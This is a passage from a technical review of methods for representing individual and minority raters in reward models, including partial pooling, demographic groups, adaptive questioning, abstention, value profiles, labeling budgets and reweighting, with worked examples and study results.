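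These figures are averages, and Dong and colleagues give no separate result for new users who disagree with most others. Personal-LLM shows that blending the eight reward models can create more users. If the new users came from such blends, each would be a mixture of people the system had already learned to predict, which is the opposite of Ines's situation.

User 8 isn't much like Ines either. This user dissents on two thirds of all comparisons, so the training data contain many dissenting choices. The simulated users are also perfectly consistent, unlike real people. Dong and colleagues' third dataset contains human raters' preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, but they used only the five raters who had labeled the most. All five agreed with the majority vote on 81% to 87% of comparisons, so there was no dissenter to test.

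They also warn of a "personalization tax". When they fine-tuned a reward model on individual P-SOUPS users, its score on a safety benchmark fell from 0.92 to 0.82. But the shared model's score fell further, to 0.70, so the loss may come more from the training data than from fitting individuals.

### Separating what people share from how they differ

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, designed a model that makes it easy to check what its individual parameters contribute. Like LoRe, it gives each user weights on a few shared patterns, but it writes the weights for user *u* as

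*w<sub>u</sub>* = *w̄* + *δ<sub>u</sub>*,

where *w̄* is common to everyone and *δ<sub>u</sub>* is the user's own departure from it. A penalty keeps the departures small. Setting every *δ<sub>u</sub>* to zero leaves a single model for the whole population, and the resulting drop in accuracy measures what the individual parts were worth.

The individual terms did not measurably improve predictions on two collections of real people's preferences between chatbot responses. For the 200 people used from Community Alignment, who made a median of 225 comparisons each, removing the terms changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, give or take 0.19. The result was the same without the penalty and for the people with the most data. In PRISM, which covers value-laden topics but has far fewer comparisons per person, the preferences fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than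 preferences fitted to someone else.

Adapting the model to new users didn't help either. Its shared part alone predicted 66.6% of their choices. Accuracy fell to 65.4% when the model also fitted an individual term to five of a person's comparisons, and was 66.1% with 50. This looks like the failure from noisy estimates that partial pooling is supposed to prevent.

Eldagla and colleagues tested whether the method could detect individual differences by creating 60 artificial users, each with a different mix of likes and dislikes drawn from ten concepts. A single shared direction predicted 52% of their choices, and a user's own direction predicted 91%. They also added a strong artificial preference to PRISM's real responses, with one group of users favoring it and another opposing it, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

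So the method can find individual differences when they are strong and involve concepts that many users care about. Each of the 60 artificial users was unique, but the model could learn the patterns because others cared about the same ten concepts. If many raters have views about honesty and many have views about loyalty, a model might represent the one person who combines them unusually. Ines's view is harder to represent if hardly anyone else treats honesty as a reason to condemn a kind lie. Even in the artificial population, about half of the fitted directions were closer to another user's true preferences than to those of the user they were meant to represent.

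None of these tests included a planted view held by a dozen people. The results on real data are good evidence that individual terms don't help most users in these datasets under this method, but they are averages, so they can't rule out benefits for a few users.

The same study casts doubt on LoRe's published accuracy. The code that Bose and colleagues released formatted preferred and rejected responses differently, so a model could identify the preferred one from stray brackets and quotation marks. After Eldagla and colleagues corrected the formatting, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%. They say Bose and colleagues confirmed in private correspondence that the fault had affected the published results.

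### Pooling by demographic group

When too few people are known to share Ines's opinion, a model might use data from people who share her background instead. Partial pooling works much the same way for groups as for individuals, and it pulls the estimates for small groups more strongly toward the population average.

The number of raters in a group matters more here than the number of labels. Suppose the variance between people within a group is ten times the variance between group averages. A group of ten raters then gets a weight of at most one half on its own average, however many labels those ten people provide.

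Homan and colleagues analyzed safety ratings from 252 people, only ten of whom identified as Indigenous. The raters judged 1,340 conversations between people and a chatbot as safe, unsafe or unsure, and each rated about 400 on average. The multilevel model includes a partially pooled adjustment for each rater and each conversation, along with terms for race or ethnicity, gender, age, education and combinations of these. The demographic terms have weak priors, so the model pulls small groups only slightly toward the average, and its estimates for them remain visibly uncertain.

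Some of the estimates are below. A ratio above 1 means a stronger tendency toward "unsafe". The first two rows each compare one group with White raters, and the other rows show the additional effect of a combination.

| Group or combination | Estimated ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian (46 raters) | 3.08 | 2.17 to 4.39 |
| Indigenous (10 raters) | 2.27 | 1.24 to 4.23 |
| East Asian and a woman | 0.47 | 0.23 to 0.93 |
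| South Asian and a woman | 1.56 | 0.87 to 2.83 |
| Indigenous and at most a high-school education | 3.12 | 0.79 to 15.71 |
| East Asian and "other" education | 1.00 | 0.05 to 24.84 |

Homan and colleagues conclude that combinations of characteristics matter in ways that single characteristics don't reveal. The result for East Asian women supports this, but the result for Indigenous raters with less education, which they call striking, is much weaker evidence. Its interval runs from a slight decrease to a nearly sixteenfold increase, and the estimate can only be based on a handful of people. The last row probably describes a combination with almost no raters, so its estimate reflects little beyond the model's starting assumptions.

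More ratings from the same people would hardly have narrowed the interval. Using the variation between raters in the same model, we can roughly predict the interval if the ten Indigenous and 48 White raters had each judged an unlimited number of conversations. For an estimate of 2.27, it runs from about 1.2 to 4.2, almost exactly the interval in the table. Only more Indigenous raters could narrow it. Homan and colleagues accordingly recommend that, when money is short, researchers have more people rate each item and each person rate fewer items. That is sensible for group estimates, but it would leave a per-rater model with even fewer labels from each individual.

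A precise group estimate would still miss people who disagree with their own group. In the model with no demographic information, a rater one standard deviation stricter than average differed from the average by a ratio of 2.33. Including all the demographic terms and their combinations reduced that ratio only to 2.25, so nearly all the variation between raters was among people with the same recorded background.

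In one conversation from the study, a user mentioned looking for a "lynching tree", and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, including 16 of the 23 Black raters but only 9 of the 25 White raters. A model that predicted "unsafe" for everyone would be wrong about 23 of the 48 Black and White raters, while one that predicted the more common answer in each group would be wrong about 16.

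The group model does better overall, but it is still wrong about the seven Black raters who didn't call the reply unsafe. It also adds errors for the nine White raters who did. Those nine agreed with most of the pool, but the model would misrepresent them because they disagreed with other White raters.

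## What improves predictions for dissenters with few labels?

If a model can't predict Ines's judgments from her demographic group, it needs more information from Ines herself or from people who share her view. Researchers have several ways to get this information, but they nearly always report the benefit as an average over all raters, so to judge how a method would affect dissenters, we also have to look at how it works.

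### Asking more informative questions

Some labels reveal much more about Ines than others. We can measure the difference in the earlier low-rank example, where she puts weight *w* on an honesty pattern and 1 − *w* on a harm pattern. In a logistic model, the information that one label carries about *w* is

*p*(1 − *p*) × slope²,

where *p* is the predicted chance that she says "wrong" and the slope is how fast her score changes with *w*. The first factor is largest when the model can't guess her answer. The slope is zero when both patterns give the same score. If the current estimate of *w* is 0.5, the four acts compare as follows:

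| Act | Score | *p*(1 − *p*) | Slope | Information about *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the cash from the wallet | 2.5 | 0.07 | −1 | 0.07 |
| Skipping the leaving party | −1.5 | 0.15 | −1 | 0.15 |
| Praising the bad novel | 0 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Deathbed lie | 0.3 | 0.24 | 5.4 | 7.1 |

One answer about the deathbed lie is worth about a hundred answers about the wallet.

The items that divide the pool most aren't necessarily the best ones to ask a dissenter about. A case of petty theft might split raters evenly but reveal nothing about their views on lies. Rare dissent also barely changes the pool's overall disagreement. In the earlier pool of 1,000 raters, the twelve who object to kind lies raise the share of "wrong" labels on such a lie from 27.0% to 27.6%. *ACTOR* (Wang and Plank, 2023) combines separate output layers with rules for choosing which items to label next. The rule that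 worked best overall favors items where the predictions for the raters as a group are most uncertain. It matched training on the full data while using up to 70% fewer labels, but that result describes average performance, and a rule based on the group's uncertainty could easily skip Ines's topic.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces PReF, a system that chooses questions for each person individually. PReF gives each person weights on shared patterns, much as LoRe does. After each answer, it calculates how uncertain the weights still are, then asks the person to make the comparison whose predicted result could change most within that uncertainty. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF's AUC (a ranking measure that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking) was 10–15% higher than that of a single model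 shared by everyone. Fifteen chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

Neither result is about dissenters. Language models simulating users made most of the choices. In one of the two datasets, each of 84 simulated users had two of fourteen possible tastes, such as a preference for short answers. Twelve users, or one in seven, therefore shared each taste, so none of the tastes was rare.

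Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, who each answered 15 questions and then compared responses tailored to them with GPT-4o's default responses. The volunteers preferred the tailored response 67% of the time (95% interval: 57% to 77%). They did not compare it with responses tailored to other volunteers, so part of this preference may come from changes that most people like.

No choice of questions can help Ines if the model has no pattern for her view. In PReF, using more than six patterns barely improved the average score, so a researcher might stop at six and leave hers out.

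PReF's advantage is also in some doubt. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) tested PReF on new simulated users from Personal-LLM. In the setting with the most diverse preferences, PReF predicted 81.1% of their choices, while a shared model predicted 90.5%. The test used fixed sets of past choices, so it apparently left out PReF's method of choosing questions.

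Choosing which questions to ask a rater has drawbacks even when it works. The researcher must be able to go back to the rater. The most informative items are usually controversial, and Boerstler and colleagues found that people are least consistent on controversial items, so it would be wise to repeat some of them. Labels on chosen items also exaggerate how often Ines dissents in general, so the test labels should come from a separate random sample.

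### Predicting less confidently, or not at all

A model that has seen three labels from Ines could at least treat its picture of her as provisional. Lee and colleagues' method, variational reward factorization, does this by turning each of a person's past choices into an estimate of their preferences, μ<sub>*i*</sub>, with its own variance *v<sub>i</sub>*. It then combines the estimates, giving more weight to the precise ones:

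μ = Σ(μ<sub>*i*</sub>/*v<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ(1/*v<sub>i</sub>*), with variance *v* = 1 / Σ(1/*v<sub>i</sub>*).

Each added choice lowers the variance. A weakness of the formula is that two contradictory choices lower the variance as much as two that agree, if their individual variances are the same.

The method next compares the person with a small set of shared patterns, each of which also has a mean and a variance, and gives more weight to the patterns that lie closer. Suppose these weighted patterns favor one response over another by *m* on average, and that *V* measures how much the patterns differ about it. The predicted chance that the person prefers that response is

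σ(*m* / √(1 + π*V*/8)).

If *m* is 2, this gives 88% when the patterns agree completely and 73% when *V* is 8. The figure never drops below 50%, however large *V* becomes, because dividing *m* by a positive number can't change its sign. So at prediction time, uncertainty makes a wrong guess about Ines less confident but doesn't correct it. Any correction has to come from the weights and patterns the model learned in training.

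The gains are consistent but mostly small on real people. For new users in PRISM, the method was 61.6% accurate, compared with 60.2% for the shared model. When each new user supplied only one comparison, the method beat its best competitor by 1.9 points. On simulated users from Personal-LLM, it was 95.1% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the shared model, though a shared model can score that high only if the users mostly agree.

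The predicted probabilities also became more reliable in PRISM, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.084 to 0.027, but the gap rose slightly on one of two versions of a dataset of summaries. Lee and colleagues grouped users by how uncertain the model was about them and found gains in every group, but did not group them by how often they disagree with others.

A system with a usable measure of uncertainty could decline to predict, which researchers call abstention. Lee and colleagues don't test this. The table illustrates what abstention might do, using the earlier invented example in which the average rater scores a kind lie at +1 and Ines at −1, with σ² = 4 and τ² = 1. It assumes that each person's labels come out exactly as expected, and shows the more probable answer and the model's confidence in it.

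| Labels on kind lies | Average rater | Ines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | fine, 84% | fine, 84% |
| 1 | fine, 87% | fine, 75% |
| 4 | fine, 92% | even |
| 8 | fine, 96% | wrong, 72% |
| 16 | fine, 99% | wrong, 91% |

Suppose the system predicts only when its confidence is at least 80%. It would make no prediction for Ines from her first label through her tenth, and would predict correctly from the eleventh on. That seems better than confidently misrepresenting her. But the average rater would always get a prediction, so most of the missing predictions would be for dissenters. If the system used the majority label whenever it declined to predict, Ines would be no better off.

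Abstention can protect Ines only after she has given some sign of dissent. In the first row, she hasn't labeled any kind lies yet, and the system predicts "fine" for her with 84% confidence. That figure is perfectly calibrated for the pool, since 84% of raters lean toward "fine", but it is wrong for every dissenter.

### Describing the rater

A researcher can also give the model information about Ines besides her labels. Her age, gender, race and education are the easiest facts to collect, but the obvious objection is that the model would then represent a stereotype of people like Ines instead of Ines herself.

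In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested what a language model learns from facts about raters. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 147,297 labels from 2,614 American raters, who had judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. One version of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics, an arbitrary ID number, or both.

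For raters who appeared in training, demographics improved predictions a little, and the rater's ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID didn't help further. For new raters, demographics made almost no difference. The improvement from demographics for known raters came mainly from people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data, so the model was apparently using the combination to identify individual raters.

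Demographics are therefore a poor substitute for the person, as the stereotype objection holds, although the model in this study didn't learn a useful stereotype either. But Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics improved predictions and rater IDs made them worse. They also cite a study in which attitudes related to the task mattered more than demographics. That suggests asking Ines whether a kind lie is ever acceptable before asking her age.

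One of their results is more relevant to dissent. On texts that divided raters more than the typical text did, the version with ID numbers matched the real spread of ratings better than the text-only version, and the improvement was larger than on texts with more agreement. Most raters in four of the five tasks had given around 40 to 50 labels, so this is evidence about raters with a moderate number of labels. A better match to the spread also doesn't show that the model assigned the dissent to the right people.

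*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for caution. The study compared image raters' agreement within demographic groups to their agreement with raters outside those groups. The most cohesive group, Black raters aged 18 to 27, had a ratio of 1.39. But agreement across the whole pool was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement, so even the members of this group probably disagreed with each other a great deal.

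They also prompted a small language model to judge the images as a member of each group would. The correlation with that group's ratings rose from 0.02 without demographic information to 0.23 with it. The rise was about the same for every group, which could mean the longer prompt improved the model's judgments in general. They could have tested this by prompting the model with the wrong group.

#### A summary of the person's values

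In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) describe each rater with a short text instead of demographic facts. One language model reads some of a rater's labels and writes a list of values that might explain them. They fine-tuned a second model to predict the rater's other labels from this list. They tested this second model on raters who were not in the training data and measured how much each kind of description reduced its prediction loss.

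On the four larger datasets, putting the rater's past labels directly in the model's input reduced the loss most. Value profiles kept over 70% of that benefit. They were more informative than demographics on every dataset that had both, except a survey of American political opinion, where party and ideology are strong predictors.

A profile conveniently summarizes a rater's labels, but on this evidence it loses some of the information in them. It also doesn't solve the problem of having too few labels. From Ines's label on the bad novel, the first model might generate "values honesty above kindness" or "believes that writers deserve honest readers". Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the choice may be arbitrary when several values fit. The advantage of a profile is that Ines could read it and correct it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest such editing but did not test it.

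They also sorted raters into groups that share a profile. With eight groups, predictions for the political survey and for one set of safety ratings were about as good as with individual profiles. But a rare view could easily disappear in this step. The method draws 100 individual profiles at random as candidates for the group profiles, so a view held by one rater in a hundred has a 37% chance of not being among them. Even if it is, the method chooses the eight group profiles by how much they lower the total loss, which favors common views.

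The study includes a dataset of moral judgments in which each of the 4,500 "raters" is a value, right or duty rather than a person, together with the verdicts that follow from it. Sorensen and colleagues leave the question of who is badly represented to future work.

#### Written reasons

Raters' own explanations could settle questions that a profile leaves to guesswork, as in the small studies by Blair and colleagues. Most recent work instead generates explanations in a rater's style. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) describes a model that receives a rater's predicted label probabilities and persona and writes an explanation to match. In that version, the model writes the explanation after the labels are predicted, so the explanation can't improve the predictions.

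*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning tends to replace specific reasons with generic ones. When a rater explained that two questions share a topic but differ in what they ask, the model would write only that the questions were different. In a sense, the reasons themselves regress toward the majority's. If a model reduced "writers deserve honest readers" to "dishonest", it would lose the detail that separates Ines's possible principles.

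### What a fixed budget of labels can buy

Two safety datasets are similar in size but differ in how many items each person rated. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 Americans judge all 350 conversations in one collection and kept 104 of these raters after quality checks, leaving 36,400 rater-conversation pairs. They aimed for equal numbers of raters in twelve combinations of age and ethnicity. Rastogi and colleagues' dataset, DIVE, has 31,980 responses from 637 raters, who were spread almost evenly over 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. Each person rated about 50 of 1,000 images.

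If one person in a hundred holds a view, DICES would include about one such person, who gave 350 labels, and DIVE about six, who gave 50 labels each. Balanced recruitment changes how many such people are included only if the view is more common in some groups than in others. The change could be large for a view found mainly in a group that makes up 0.5% of the public, since each of DIVE's 30 groups makes up about 3.3% of its pool.

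DIVE also favors images on which six earlier judgments were split. Images with an even split ranked first, and those with only one "unsafe" judgment ranked fourth. This finds common disagreements efficiently, but it gives low priority to items on which one person disagrees with everyone else.

Suppose we can collect 36,000 labels, 1% of people share Ines's view, and a tenth of the items are about kind lies. The last column uses the shrinkage formula with the ratio of 4.

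| Raters | Labels each | Expected people with the view | Chance of none | Labels on kind lies from each | Weight on a person's own record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36,000 | 1 | 360 | 0% | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 3,600 | 10 | 36 | 0% | 1 | 0.20 |
| 720 | 50 | 7 | 0.1% | 5 | 0.56 |
| 360 | 100 | 4 | 3% | 10 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 360 | 1 | 37% | 36 | 0.90 |

Ines needs more than 40 labels in all to pass the earlier threshold of four labels on kind lies. Of these plans, 50 labels each is the cheapest per person that meets that requirement. DIVE raters earned $22.50 for a session of about that length, or 45 cents a label. At that rate, the whole budget would be around $16,000.

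Barreto and colleagues reach a different recommendation from theory. They bound the gap between a model's average loss on its training data and its average loss over the whole population. With *m* raters who give *n* labels each, and a reasonably large *m*, the bound is roughly

√(2*g*(*V*<sub>within</sub>/(*mn*) + *V*<sub>between</sub>/*m*)).

*V*<sub>within</sub> measures how much the loss varies across one person's items, *V*<sub>between</sub> measures how much people's average losses differ, and *g* depends on how certain we want to be. With a fixed budget *mn*, the first term stays constant and the second shrinks as *m* grows, so the best plan is to collect one label from each of as many raters as possible.

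That advice is suited to the bound's subject, how well a model's training performance reflects its performance on people in general. It is little help in learning about any particular person. If every rater gave only one label, no rater's record would show that objecting to flattery goes with objecting to deathbed lies.

A third consideration is whether the shared view forms a visible pattern. By the earlier rule, with a difference of one standard deviation, the people who hold the view must supply more than √(*NM*) labels on the disputed items, where *N* is the number of raters and *M* the number of items. Suppose they make up a share *s* of raters and the view affects a share *t* of items. A budget of *B* labels then yields about *stB* such labels however we divide it. The threshold is lowest when everyone labels everything, because *NM* then equals *B*, and the requirement becomes

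*B* > 1/(*st*)².

With *s* at 1% and *t* at 10%, this takes a million labels. If half the items concerned kind lies, it would take 40,000. Which items are labeled therefore matters much more here than whether to add raters or collect more labels from each. But to choose the items this way, the researcher has to suspect beforehand that people disagree about kind lies.

A researcher with that suspicion could split the labeling budget into two stages. Suppose 2,000 raters first judge ten kind lies each, using 20,000 labels. As before, dissenters call each lie "wrong" 73% of the time and ordinary raters 27%. Suppose also that 1% of the raters are dissenters and 5% click at random. The researcher then calls back everyone who answered "wrong" at least six times. On average, this group would include 18 of the 20 dissenters, 54 ordinary raters and 38 careless ones. The remaining 16,000 labels are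 enough for about 145 more from each person in it.

This would give the model far more information about dissenters than any row of the table, for the same labeling budget. However, this is only a calculation, and it treats all ordinary raters as identical, when some would fall between the two camps. It also shows that careless raters would outnumber dissenters two to one among those called back, so the second stage should include repeated questions and questions with an undisputed answer.

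### Giving minority raters more weight

Reweighting needs no new labels. The researcher multiplies the training loss on some raters' labels by a factor *c*, so that the model loses more by getting those raters wrong. For parameters that belong to one person, this is the same as weakening the shrinkage. The weight on a rater's own record becomes

*cn* / (*cn* + σ²/τ²).

With *c* = 10 and the ratio of 4, a single label gets a weight of 0.71 instead of 0.20, as though Ines had given the same answer ten times. In the earlier example, the chance that the model puts her on the correct side after one label rises from 7% to 62%. The extra weight has to go to the right people, because giving an ordinary rater the same factor by mistake lowers that person's chance from 99% to 76%.

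Picking raters by how often they depart from the majority would mostly pick people who aren't dissenters. In the earlier calculation, only 17.5% of raters with two departures in five labels were dissenters, so over four fifths of the extra weight would go to ordinary or careless people. Careless raters can easily outnumber dissenters. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for poor work, while about one rater in a pool that size would hold a view shared by 1% of people.

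Reweighting also makes the shared parts of a model noisier. If twelve dissenters in a pool of 1,000 get ten times the usual weight, the pool averages out random error only about as well as 561 equally weighted raters would. This is because giving a label ten times the weight also multiplies its error by ten, whereas the errors in ten separate labels would partly cancel.

There is little evidence on weighting dissenters directly. The closest is from *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024), which tests strategies for choosing who labels next. Strategies that aggressively seek diverse labels improved the representation of minority voices, especially early in training. They were most useful with a large pool of raters. According to the paper, trying to collect every possible label equally can make a model oversensitive to small minorities or noise. The paper measures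 outcomes for minority voices separately from overall fit, which most work on these remedies does not do.

Coordinated raters are a harder problem than careless ones because they agree with each other and repeat their answers reliably. Suppose one person controls twelve accounts that all call every kind lie "wrong". Because their answers never vary, these accounts differ more from ordinary raters than twelve real dissenters would, and their pattern is about 2.5 times as large by the earlier measure. A rule that favors small, consistent groups would therefore favor the fake group over the real dissenters.

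A safer scheme sets weights without looking at raters' answers, as LoRe does by weighting raters equally. Equal weighting doesn't favor dissenters over other raters with few labels. Someone with twelve accounts would also still get twelve times the weight of someone with one, so the researcher would have to check that each account belongs to a different person.
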